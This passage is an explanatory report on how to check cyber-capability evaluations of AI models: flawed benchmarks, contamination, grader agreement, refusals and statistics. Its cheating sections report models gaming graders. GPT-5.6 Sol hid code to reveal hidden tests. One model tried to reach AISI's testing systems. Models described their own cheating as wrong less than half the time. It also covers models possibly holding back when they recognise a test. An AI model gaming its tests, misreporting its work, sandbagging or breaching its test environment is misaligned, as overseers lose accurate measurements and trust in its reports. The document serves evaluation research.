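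The overall score also depends on how many tasks there are at each stage of an attack. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks on breaking in and ten on spreading through a network, and a model solves 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The model's overall score is 70%. But an attack needs both stages, and if success at one doesn't affect the other, the chance of completing both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The tool should report a score for each stage, since the 70% mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the builder included.

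Automatic grading can distort that choice. The Network warns that it pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily. Tricking an employee or negotiating a ransom is harder to score than capturing a flag, which may partly explain why Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering. A builder whose tool has gaps like these may have to write new tests. NIST published a draft method for this in August 2026, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage way to build assessments around an organisation's own objectives.

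### Broken tasks and the SWE-bench audit

In CVE-Bench, agents attack software with publicly known flaws. *CVE-Bench v2.0* defines two kinds of validity for such tests. A task has "task validity" if it contains no shortcuts, and "outcome validity" if an agent is scored as successful when, and only when, it completes the task. The best-documented failure of outcome validity comes from ordinary programming tasks.

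In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to fix the code. Hidden tests check that the bug has gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 because the original contained many faulty problems. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three judging each one independently, and OpenAI kept 500.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

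They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests passed only fixes written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentioned, so a good fix that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem covered three bugs when its description covered only one. The other seven problems had a mixture of faults.

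The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set of 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model that solved everything else would score 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time, so the benchmark would have had almost no room left to show progress. Because the audit concentrated on failures, it is also weak evidence about tests that are too easy to pass. *CVE-Bench v2.0* mentions that the handwritten tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss bugs in a model's code.

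A cyber task might accept only the exploit that its designer had in mind, or require the model to reach a file that the instructions don't mention. A capable model would then fail, and a developer might release it with too little protection. To prevent this, an expert should solve each task with the same instructions and tools as the model before anyone uses it. Reviewers should then audit a sample of both failures and successes, and repeat the audit whenever the best models stop improving.

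Expert checking takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit took at least 828 reviews, and it found flaws that three reviewers per problem had missed two years earlier. Newer benchmarks still need checking. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. Experts can't check open targets such as FrontierCyber this way, because those targets may have no solution.

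### Tasks the model has already seen

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a problem called contamination. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

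To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they remembered. A separate model judged how much the three models revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID number. These examples prove that the models had seen some tasks, but they don't show how many points each model gained as a result.

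Cyber benchmarks can have the same problem because many use old competition puzzles or flaws that have since been publicly fixed. Endor Labs, a security company, points out that remembering a fix is different from looking it up, and that neither shows whether an agent can work out the answer from the code in front of it. Whether this matters depends on the threat scenario. A score that comes partly from memory may still be fair for the ransomware gang, which uses known flaws, but much too high for a spy agency that wants new ones.

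The usual way to test whether a model has seen public tasks in training is to compare its scores on them with its scores on hidden or newly written tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 55% of the new ones. If human experts take equally long over both sets, much of the 25-point gap probably comes from the model having seen the public tasks. If the experts find the new tasks harder, the gap is only weak evidence of this.

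MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST itself will test models on data that their developers can't see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes another recent hidden test, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI keeps private. Neither covers cyber yet. Outsiders can't inspect hidden tasks for the kinds of fault that OpenAI found, but an independent auditor with access to them could reduce that problem.

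### Agreement between graders and experts

Scoring partial progress towards an attack takes judgement, unlike checking whether a flag was captured, and testers increasingly use another AI model to do it. The International Network advises comparing that model's scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

The rate of agreement alone can be misleading. Suppose experts read 100 runs and count 20 successes. An AI grader also counts 20, but only 14 are the same runs. The grader agrees with the experts on 88% of the runs, yet it missed 6 of the 20 successes and counted 6 failures as successes.

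| | Grader: success | Grader: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: success | 14 | 6 |
| Experts: failure | 6 | 74 |

The two agree on 88 runs out of 100, and they give the model the same overall score, 20%. Yet the grader has missed 30% of the real successes. A grader that called every run a failure would still agree with the experts 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

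kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The builder should report missed successes and false successes separately alongside kappa, since a missed success is usually worse in a risk assessment.

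Two experts should also grade the sample separately. If they can't agree, the grading rules need work before anyone can judge the AI grader. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a similar approach at CAISI, which used disagreements among its AI reviewers to find unclear rules.

### Low scores that hide ability

Elicitation is a tester's effort to bring out the most a model can do. When it is weak, the score partly reflects the limits of the tester's methods, as the earlier results with better harnesses and larger token budgets showed. A second team can check for this by trying to beat the first team's score with its own prompts and harness. If it succeeds easily, the first score was too low. If it fails, the first score is more credible, although both teams may have missed the same technique.

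Elicitation can also inflate a score if the tester keeps adjusting the prompt to suit one set of tasks. The International Network recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result only. The Network calls mixing these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

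The percentages are a starting point, and they suit large benchmarks better than the ones most cyber testers have. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so the final group would contain eight to 12, and one lucky success would move the score by eight to 13 percentage points. A builder with so few puzzles might do better to tune on a different benchmark and save all 40 for the final test.

Sometimes a score is misleading because of the copy of the model being tested. Companies can host the same model with different settings, and some compress it to save money, which can weaken it. The Network suggests running a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores. A large difference may come from the hosting or from the developer's better harness.

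Refusals need their own check. Suppose that a model refuses 60% of the tasks in a test and solves 70% of those it attempts. If the tester counts each refusal as a failure, the score is

0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

The 28% score is a reasonable estimate of how often the protected model completes these tasks when someone simply asks, but a poor estimate of what the model can do. A jailbreak might raise its success rate to about 70%, but would add nothing for another model that attempts every task and also solves 28%.

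Reporting 70% as the first model's ability would also be a guess, because the tasks it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. Its true score could be anywhere from 28%, if it would have failed all the refused tasks, to 88%, if it would have solved them all. The tester can settle this by running the same tasks with the safeguards off. The tester can also run both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If their scores differ there too, something other than refusal is affecting the result.

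A model may refuse without saying so, by giving a vague answer or stopping early, so testers should read the failed runs as well as search them for typical refusal phrases. The Network's guide says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals.

Government testers can often make the comparison directly, because developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A testing firm that has only the public version should report the ability in this example as "at least 28%" and give the refusal rate next to it.

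### Cheating

Models also get high scores without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, two CAISI researchers, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the internet. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic grader without solving the problem.

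CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for shortcuts. GPT-5 and o3 had looked up published solutions to Cybench puzzles. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, several models had overwhelmed a server until it stopped responding, instead of using the specific flaw the task called for. These shortcuts accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, and all the models CAISI checked tried to guess at least one Cybench flag.

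Whether a shortcut should count as a success depends on what the test is meant to measure. Crashing the server is a success if the test is about taking a website offline, because an attacker with that goal doesn't care which method works. It is a failure if the tester wants to know whether the model can exploit a particular flaw and the model crashed the server some other way. Breaking into the testing system is also evidence about whether the model takes actions nobody requested, so the tester should keep those runs and record them separately.

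If a model cheats in 0.3% of runs, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. CAISI therefore has several AI reviewers read the transcripts, and people check what they flag. The reviewers became more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see cases that were never flagged.

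Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models that were questioned about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. Reviewers have to read what the model did as well as what it wrote. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, slightly above the 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

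Testers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits models in cyber tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. But if the rules are too strict, an honest model will score below its real ability. CAISI's instructions used to ban models from using any material they hadn't received, even though a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up details of the flaw.

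A few deliberately impossible tasks would be another useful check, as long as the tester runs them on well-isolated systems. Any success on one must come from cheating, memory or a faulty grader. When AISI accidentally made a task unsolvable through a setup error, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

### How cheating changed METR's estimate

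Cheating can occasionally determine the whole result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of software task it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

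| How METR treated a run with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule rests on an assumption that the data can't confirm. Counting a run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats the shortcut as skill. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

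METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, but it means METR's own test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

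The choice of rule also affects the ranking. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If a cyber tool set its danger threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under one rule and fail under the other two.

Testers should therefore choose how to count cheating before the test and publish the score under all three rules. If a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks, honestly fails 30 and cheats on 30, it scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those tasks are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. When the spread is wide enough to change a decision, testers should close the loopholes and rerun the tasks on which the model cheated, since only a new attempt can show whether it can solve them honestly. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how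 often models cheat, so the repeat should use clearer rules.

### Models that recognise a test

AISI's concern that GPT-6 Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation also applies to tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might hold back. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a lot about its test environment. GPT-5.2 did so in one of the SWE-bench tasks, predicting that "hidden tests" would check its code.

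To check whether a model performs differently when it recognises a test, a tester can put the same flaw in two settings, such as an obvious puzzle with a flag to capture and a company server with ordinary files and unrelated traffic. A lower score on the server could mean that the model did better on the puzzle because it recognised the test, or that the server's extra files and traffic made the task harder. A cleaner comparison changes only one clue, such as a sentence that calls the task an evaluation.

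Even then, equal scores don't prove much, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The International Network warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and says how to measure this is still an open research question. Testers should report any recognition they see, but no one can currently certify that a model was unaware of the test. METR says it might become more worried if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

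### A trial on known cases

After these separate checks, the builder can test the whole tool on models for which the correct result is already known. The test needs several models whose order of ability is established, and one capable model that someone has deliberately limited.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would be a good pair to include when checking whether a tool ranks models correctly, because GPT-6 Astra did much better on both AISI's Zero Energy range and Irregular's open targets. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would be harder to separate by success rate, since both solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Two models are not enough, because random guessing would rank them correctly half the time. With five models, that chance falls to 1 in 120.

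The existing ranking of models may come from flawed tests. If several older benchmarks had leaked into the same model's training data, they would all rank it too high, and a sound new assessment would seem wrong. The builder can reduce this risk by checking the assessment against some capability differences it creates itself. For example, it could run one model with all its tools and again with half of them removed, on tasks that need the missing tools.

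To create the limited model, someone outside the testing team could give a strong model a hidden instruction to abandon the harder tasks. The testers know that one model is limited, but not which one. The tool passes this part if it warns that the model's score may be too low. Ranking the model as harmless would be a serious failure, because a real model that deliberately underperformed would get the same result.

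The builder has to write down the pass criteria before testing, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The International Network recommends preregistration, which means documenting and approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before the tester gets access to the model. The criteria might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Criterion, fixed beforehand | What a failure would suggest |
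|---|---|
| The tool puts all five models in the right order | The tasks don't measure the intended ability, or there are too few of them |
| It flags the limited model | It can't tell low ability from hidden ability |
| After better elicitation, the limited model reaches 90% of its normal score | The elicitation is too weak |
| The grader and the experts reach a kappa of at least 0.8 | The grading rules or the grader need work |
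| No model solves a deliberately impossible task without the tool noticing | The cheating checks miss too much |

If the tool fails, the builder should repair it and repeat the trial with different models and new tasks. Otherwise, the repair may work only for the original models and tasks.

Passing the trial would be good evidence that the tool can rank models like the ones tested. It wouldn't show that a score of 60 means twice the danger of a score of 30. A tool that detects when a model has been crudely instructed to give up may also miss a model that has learned to hold back by itself, which is harder to detect. The result becomes less relevant as models improve, because a tool tested only on models up to GPT-6 Astra may miss a skill or a way of cheating that first appears in a later model. The tool's builder should therefore name the strongest model in the trial whenever it publishes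 a score.

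## Checking that results repeat and agree with real events

Even a tool that ranks known models correctly may give a different score when someone runs it again, or a steady score that is unrelated to later attacks. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and predictive validity is how well a score forecasts events outside the test. Testers can check reliability in a few weeks if they can pay for enough runs. Predictive validity is much harder to check because most of the relevant attacks haven't happened yet.

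### What ten runs can establish

When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated corporate network, in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint finished in six of ten. The success rate seems to have doubled, but chance could account for much of the difference. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, gives a range of plausible true rates:

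(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A method with 95% confidence produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100. For three successes in ten, the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
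| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76% to 100% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap substantially. If the checkpoints were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 37% by Fisher's exact test. The ten-run results therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, though it may well be. A tester needs between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 50 runs would cost $8,400, which is not much for a government laboratory that spent five months building the range.

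Detecting a very large difference takes far fewer runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, two equally capable models would produce a split like that by chance only about once in 455 times.

Failures are weaker evidence than they look. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about once in 20 tries, so zero successes in ten can't rule out a true rate of 26% (with 95% confidence). To rule out a rate of r, a tester needs enough consecutive failures, n, to satisfy

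(1 − r)ⁿ < 0.05.

For a rate of 1%, n is 299 tests, which would cost about $50,000 at the price above. For the invented rate of 1.5 unrequested attacks per million jobs from the earlier example, n is about two million. No laboratory can run that many realistic tests, so only usage records can provide evidence about rates that low.

News reports often pick out a single run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in just over five hours. The median was 15.4 hours, so the five-hour figure probably comes from one unusually fast run. Defenders need the fastest time to estimate how soon an attack could finish, and the median to plan for a typical attack.

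### Many runs, one network

The intervals above describe only what would happen if the tester repeated the same test. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs began with the router error that let it reach internal systems. A thousand more runs would have given a more precise success rate for a network with that error, but no information about a network without it.

To estimate how a model would do on networks in general, a tester has to sample networks as well as runs. Roughly,

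error² = (spread between networks)² ÷ number of networks + (spread between runs)² ÷ total number of runs.

Suppose a model's true success rate varies between networks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and individual runs on one network vary with a standard deviation of 40. After a hundred runs on a single network, the estimate of the model's average success rate across networks has a standard error of about 30 points, almost all of it from the choice of network. Ten runs on each of ten networks use the same number of tokens but reduce the error to about 10 points. These figures hold only if the tester chose the networks at random from the ones that matter, and nobody has built cyber ranges that way.

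Unlike most companies' networks, Zero Energy also has no cloud services, real users or security staff. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy's software updates dated from before September 2026 and that the goal was narrow (recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password). Nobody can say whether the success rate would be higher or lower on a typical company's network.

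Test designers call this external validity, meaning whether test results hold in the real world. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate both external validity and reproducibility, according to the best-practice guide discussed earlier, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A tester can't establish external validity for company networks in general with a single range, however many times they run it.

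### When several laboratories test the same model

A laboratory that repeats its own test may repeat its mistakes, so a second laboratory's result is better evidence. The largest attempt at this in cyber testing was the third joint testing exercise of the same Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the Network published the results in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver.

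*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports cyber tests run by AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia, with Kenya, Canada and South Korea helping with the analysis. The testers ran two open models, labelled Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. All three first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to make sure their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings.

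| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (Intercode or Cybench) | Model E solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench; Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2% |
| Temperature, the randomness of the model's output (0.55 to 1.15) | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; Model F's hardly changed |
| Token limit (2.5 million to 5 million) | Almost no extra successes |
| Tools (no Python tool, or no command-line tool) | Slightly fewer successes, but on Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for Model E and 120 for Model F |
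| Prompt (extra instructions on how to reason) | No significant effect, and slightly lower average scores |

The difference in the models' sensitivity to temperature may come from the set-up rather than the models themselves. Seah and colleagues think Model F may have been less sensitive because it ran with two further settings that restrict unlikely word choices, while Model E ran without them. Their summary of best practices attributes the drop to Model F, but their detailed results show it for Model E, so a reader who relied only on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

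Faults in the test environment also affected the two models unequally. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a failed download, in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. These faults didn't necessarily cause the failures, and a stronger model might have worked around them. But in one puzzle, the instructions named "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Some of Model E's lead over Model F could therefore come from how each model handles broken tasks.

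The exercise is better evidence about which settings matter than about whether laboratories agree, because the three institutes varied different settings and the main analysis compares models and settings, not institutes. The exercise also showed why one attempt per task isn't enough. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 49%.

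Some of its advice is already out of date. The 2025 models gained almost nothing beyond a million tokens, but AISI later found that the best models needed at least 30 million to finish The Last Ones. A tester who still used this exercise's token limits would badly underestimate a current model.

The Network doesn't appear to have published a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members met in Seoul that year and planned to agree on further best practices afterwards, especially for agents. Smaller groups have continued joint testing. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). This test is relevant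 to buyers but doesn't measure agents' ability to carry out attacks.

AISI and CAISI went further in cyber with a joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. Kimi K3's true success rate could still be up to about 7%, but the gap is far too large to be chance. It is less clear how well the result applies to other software, because all 41 tasks involve one component of the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that Kimi K3's overall capability estimate had a wider confidence interval because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

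A joint assessment combines two institutes' expertise, but doesn't show whether they would have got the same result separately. To find out, two laboratories would have to test the same checkpoint with the same code and settings, without seeing each other's scores. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, there would be a fault in at least one laboratory's testing. The laboratories could then repeat the test, each using its own harness and prompts, and any new difference in scores would probably come from elicitation.

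### A shared format for results

Laboratories can't compare scores unless they record them the same way. Testers often save results in incompatible formats, and two software packages can give different scores on supposedly the same test. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions, launched a common format called Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Its *Every Eval Ever Datastore* holds results in this format from public leaderboards, research papers and people's own test runs.

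One record there is for an older Grok model's score on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. It lists the organisation that ran the test, its status as a third party, the testing software and version, the metric, the range of possible scores, and the score. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, testers can also display a score on the model's Hugging Face page, with a link back to the full record.

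The Grok score of 0.038, or 3.8%, could be one success in 26 tasks, with a 95% interval from under 1% to about 19%, or ten in 260, with an interval of about 2% to 7%. A cyber record should therefore give the number of successes, tasks and attempts as well as the percentage. It should also give the settings listed earlier, such as the harness and token budget, and the outcome of each run. TechInformed's headline says Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, while The Decoder reports that it got halfway. Both could be true if the model finished at least once but got about halfway on average, and a list of run outcomes would show whether it did.

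Cyber testers can't publish everything. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would still withhold sensitive cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. Testers can record scores and settings without including either. A common format for these records helps people notice when two results are comparable, but it doesn't fix a flawed test.

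### What banned accounts show about real misuse

To check predictive validity, testers have to compare scores with what attackers do, and developers have some of the best records of this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to analyse. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched the actions to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

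| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges, or the final damage | 22.5% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers used Claude mostly to prepare attacks, and much less often once they were inside a network. This agrees fairly well with test results from that period, since no model finished The Last Ones until April 2026, just after the study period ended. But the pattern could also have arisen because some attackers didn't need help inside a network and others stopped before they got into one. The accounts are also better evidence of what people asked for than of what worked on a victim's system.

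The share of accounts that Anthropic's ARiES score rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The score adds points for the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The researchers added these components instead of multiplying them so that a user with working malware but no known victim would still get a high score. This is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means the total isn't an estimate of harm. Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

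The rise is too large to be random variation, if each half of the year had roughly the same number of accounts. Selection bias is a bigger problem, because Anthropic can study only the attackers it catches. Suppose that 500 higher-risk and 500 low-risk attackers used Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 100 higher-risk and 200 low-risk attackers, so a third of the banned accounts are higher-risk. It then gets better at recognising dangerous behaviour, and in the second half it catches 250 higher-risk attackers and still 200 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share of banned accounts rises to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

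The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They think attackers' behaviour changed too, because more of them asked for help with work inside a victim's network. Searches for user accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool development fell by 12%. These changes support their view, but better detection of attacks inside networks would produce the same pattern. The study also leaves out attackers who used another company's model or an open-weight one, and those are the attackers that Anthropic's safeguards are most likely to have driven away.

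The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools so that the model could carry out many stages of the attack by itself. This single case suggests, as the earlier tests did, that testers are right to give models a strong harness, since a capable attacker used one.

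### Other comparisons with the real world

Field trials on real systems, with the owner's permission, avoid some of the problems with misuse records. In the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine British government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. They met weekly for a month and recorded 407 findings, including critical flaws that could have let outsiders bypass logins or run their own code. One flaw could have let anyone run code on a government project's automated build system by posting a specially written comment. The teams fixed all the critical flaws.

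The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The 407 findings included flaws that the teams already knew about and had protected against, so the cost per new, serious flaw was higher. The trial had no comparison group searching the same code with ordinary tools, so it can't show how many of the flaws those tools would have missed. The teams scanned public code instead of attacking live networks, so the trial provides evidence only about finding flaws, which is one part of an attack.

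The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that, with good tools and well-designed tasks, many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code. If that is right, a large gap between two of these models on a benchmark may not predict a large gap in how well they scan code.

Randomised studies can isolate the model's effect by randomly assigning people to attempt an attack, with or without the model, in a safe environment. They are expensive partly because they need many people. If 5 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but a gap at least that large would appear about 19% of the time even if the model made no difference. Researchers would need about 60 people in each group to detect such an effect reliably. The volunteers may also differ from criminals in skill and patience.

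Incident records cover real attackers and real damage, but they are often vague about the role of AI. The Jakarta Post reports that separate "AI-assisted" attacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it does not name a model or explain what the AI did. Victims may not know whether the attacker used AI to plan the whole intrusion or only to correct the spelling in one email.

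Written forecasts take little effort and make mistakes harder to explain away. A tool's builder states in advance what a score implies will happen, by when, and how someone will check. For example, models can now finish ranges like The Last Ones, so if range scores predict misuse, the share of banned accounts that used Claude to move through networks should rise from 6.5%. A builder could publish a forecast of, say, at least 13% for the following year. Anthropic would still need to use the same selection rules, or the change might again come from better detection. A forecast can also be so cautious that it is almost certain to be right, so the builder should compare it with a simple alternative, such as assuming that last year's rate will continue.

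### Why proof comes too late

The attacks that matter most are rare, so forecasts of them are hard to check against real events. If one assessor puts the chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack at 10% a year and another puts it at 2%, a year without such an attack has a 90% probability under the higher estimate and a 98% probability under the lower one. That year favours the lower estimate by only 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 35 such years in a row to favour it by 20 to 1. A single attack would favour the higher estimate by five to one, but a tool isn't much use if it takes a catastrophe to validate it.

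Attributing an attack to a model adds more uncertainty. OpenAI could identify its own models in the Hugging Face break-in because it was running them. An investigator who finds malware on a hospital's network has no record of the attacker's model use, and an attacker using a downloaded model leaves no log with the developer. Even proof that an attacker used a model doesn't show how much the model helped, since the attack might have succeeded without it.

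Models also change faster than evidence accumulates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December AISI had published results for its successor, which did the same job in less than half the time. A year of incidents would therefore involve several models with different safeguards and harnesses. Pooling incidents across models would give a larger sample, but it would be valid only if a score means the same thing for each model.

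A tool can also look wrong because people acted on its warning. If a high score leads a developer to restrict access and companies to fix their systems, few attacks may follow. After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. If they follow his advice, damage could fall as models' scores rise. Restricting the most capable models could even make scores correlate negatively with misuse, because criminals would do most of their damage with the weaker models they can get. An assessor has to account for access and defences before concluding that the score was wrong.

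### What partial validation can show

A builder can still check individual links between a score and the harm it is supposed to forecast. For example, a field trial can check the chance that an attack succeeds, so the builder need not wait for a catastrophe. Mathur quotes AISI's list of what an attacker would still have to do after the Zero Energy result: put the model's abilities to use, get initial access, and avoid or outpace the people watching the network. A permitted attack on a real company's network, with its security team on duty, could measure how often a model manages each of these. The result would apply only to that company and team, but it would replace at least one guess in the damage formula with a measurement.

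The builder could also check whether the tool ranks models in the right order. The builder would score five models, publish the ranking, then give each model the same harness and budget to search the same real code. Experts would confirm the flaws without knowing which model had found them. If ranking the models by confirmed flaws gave exactly the same order, the match would be unlikely to be due to chance. If several models found similar numbers of flaws, as the British government's pilot suggests they might, the builder should report groups of roughly equal models instead of a strict order.

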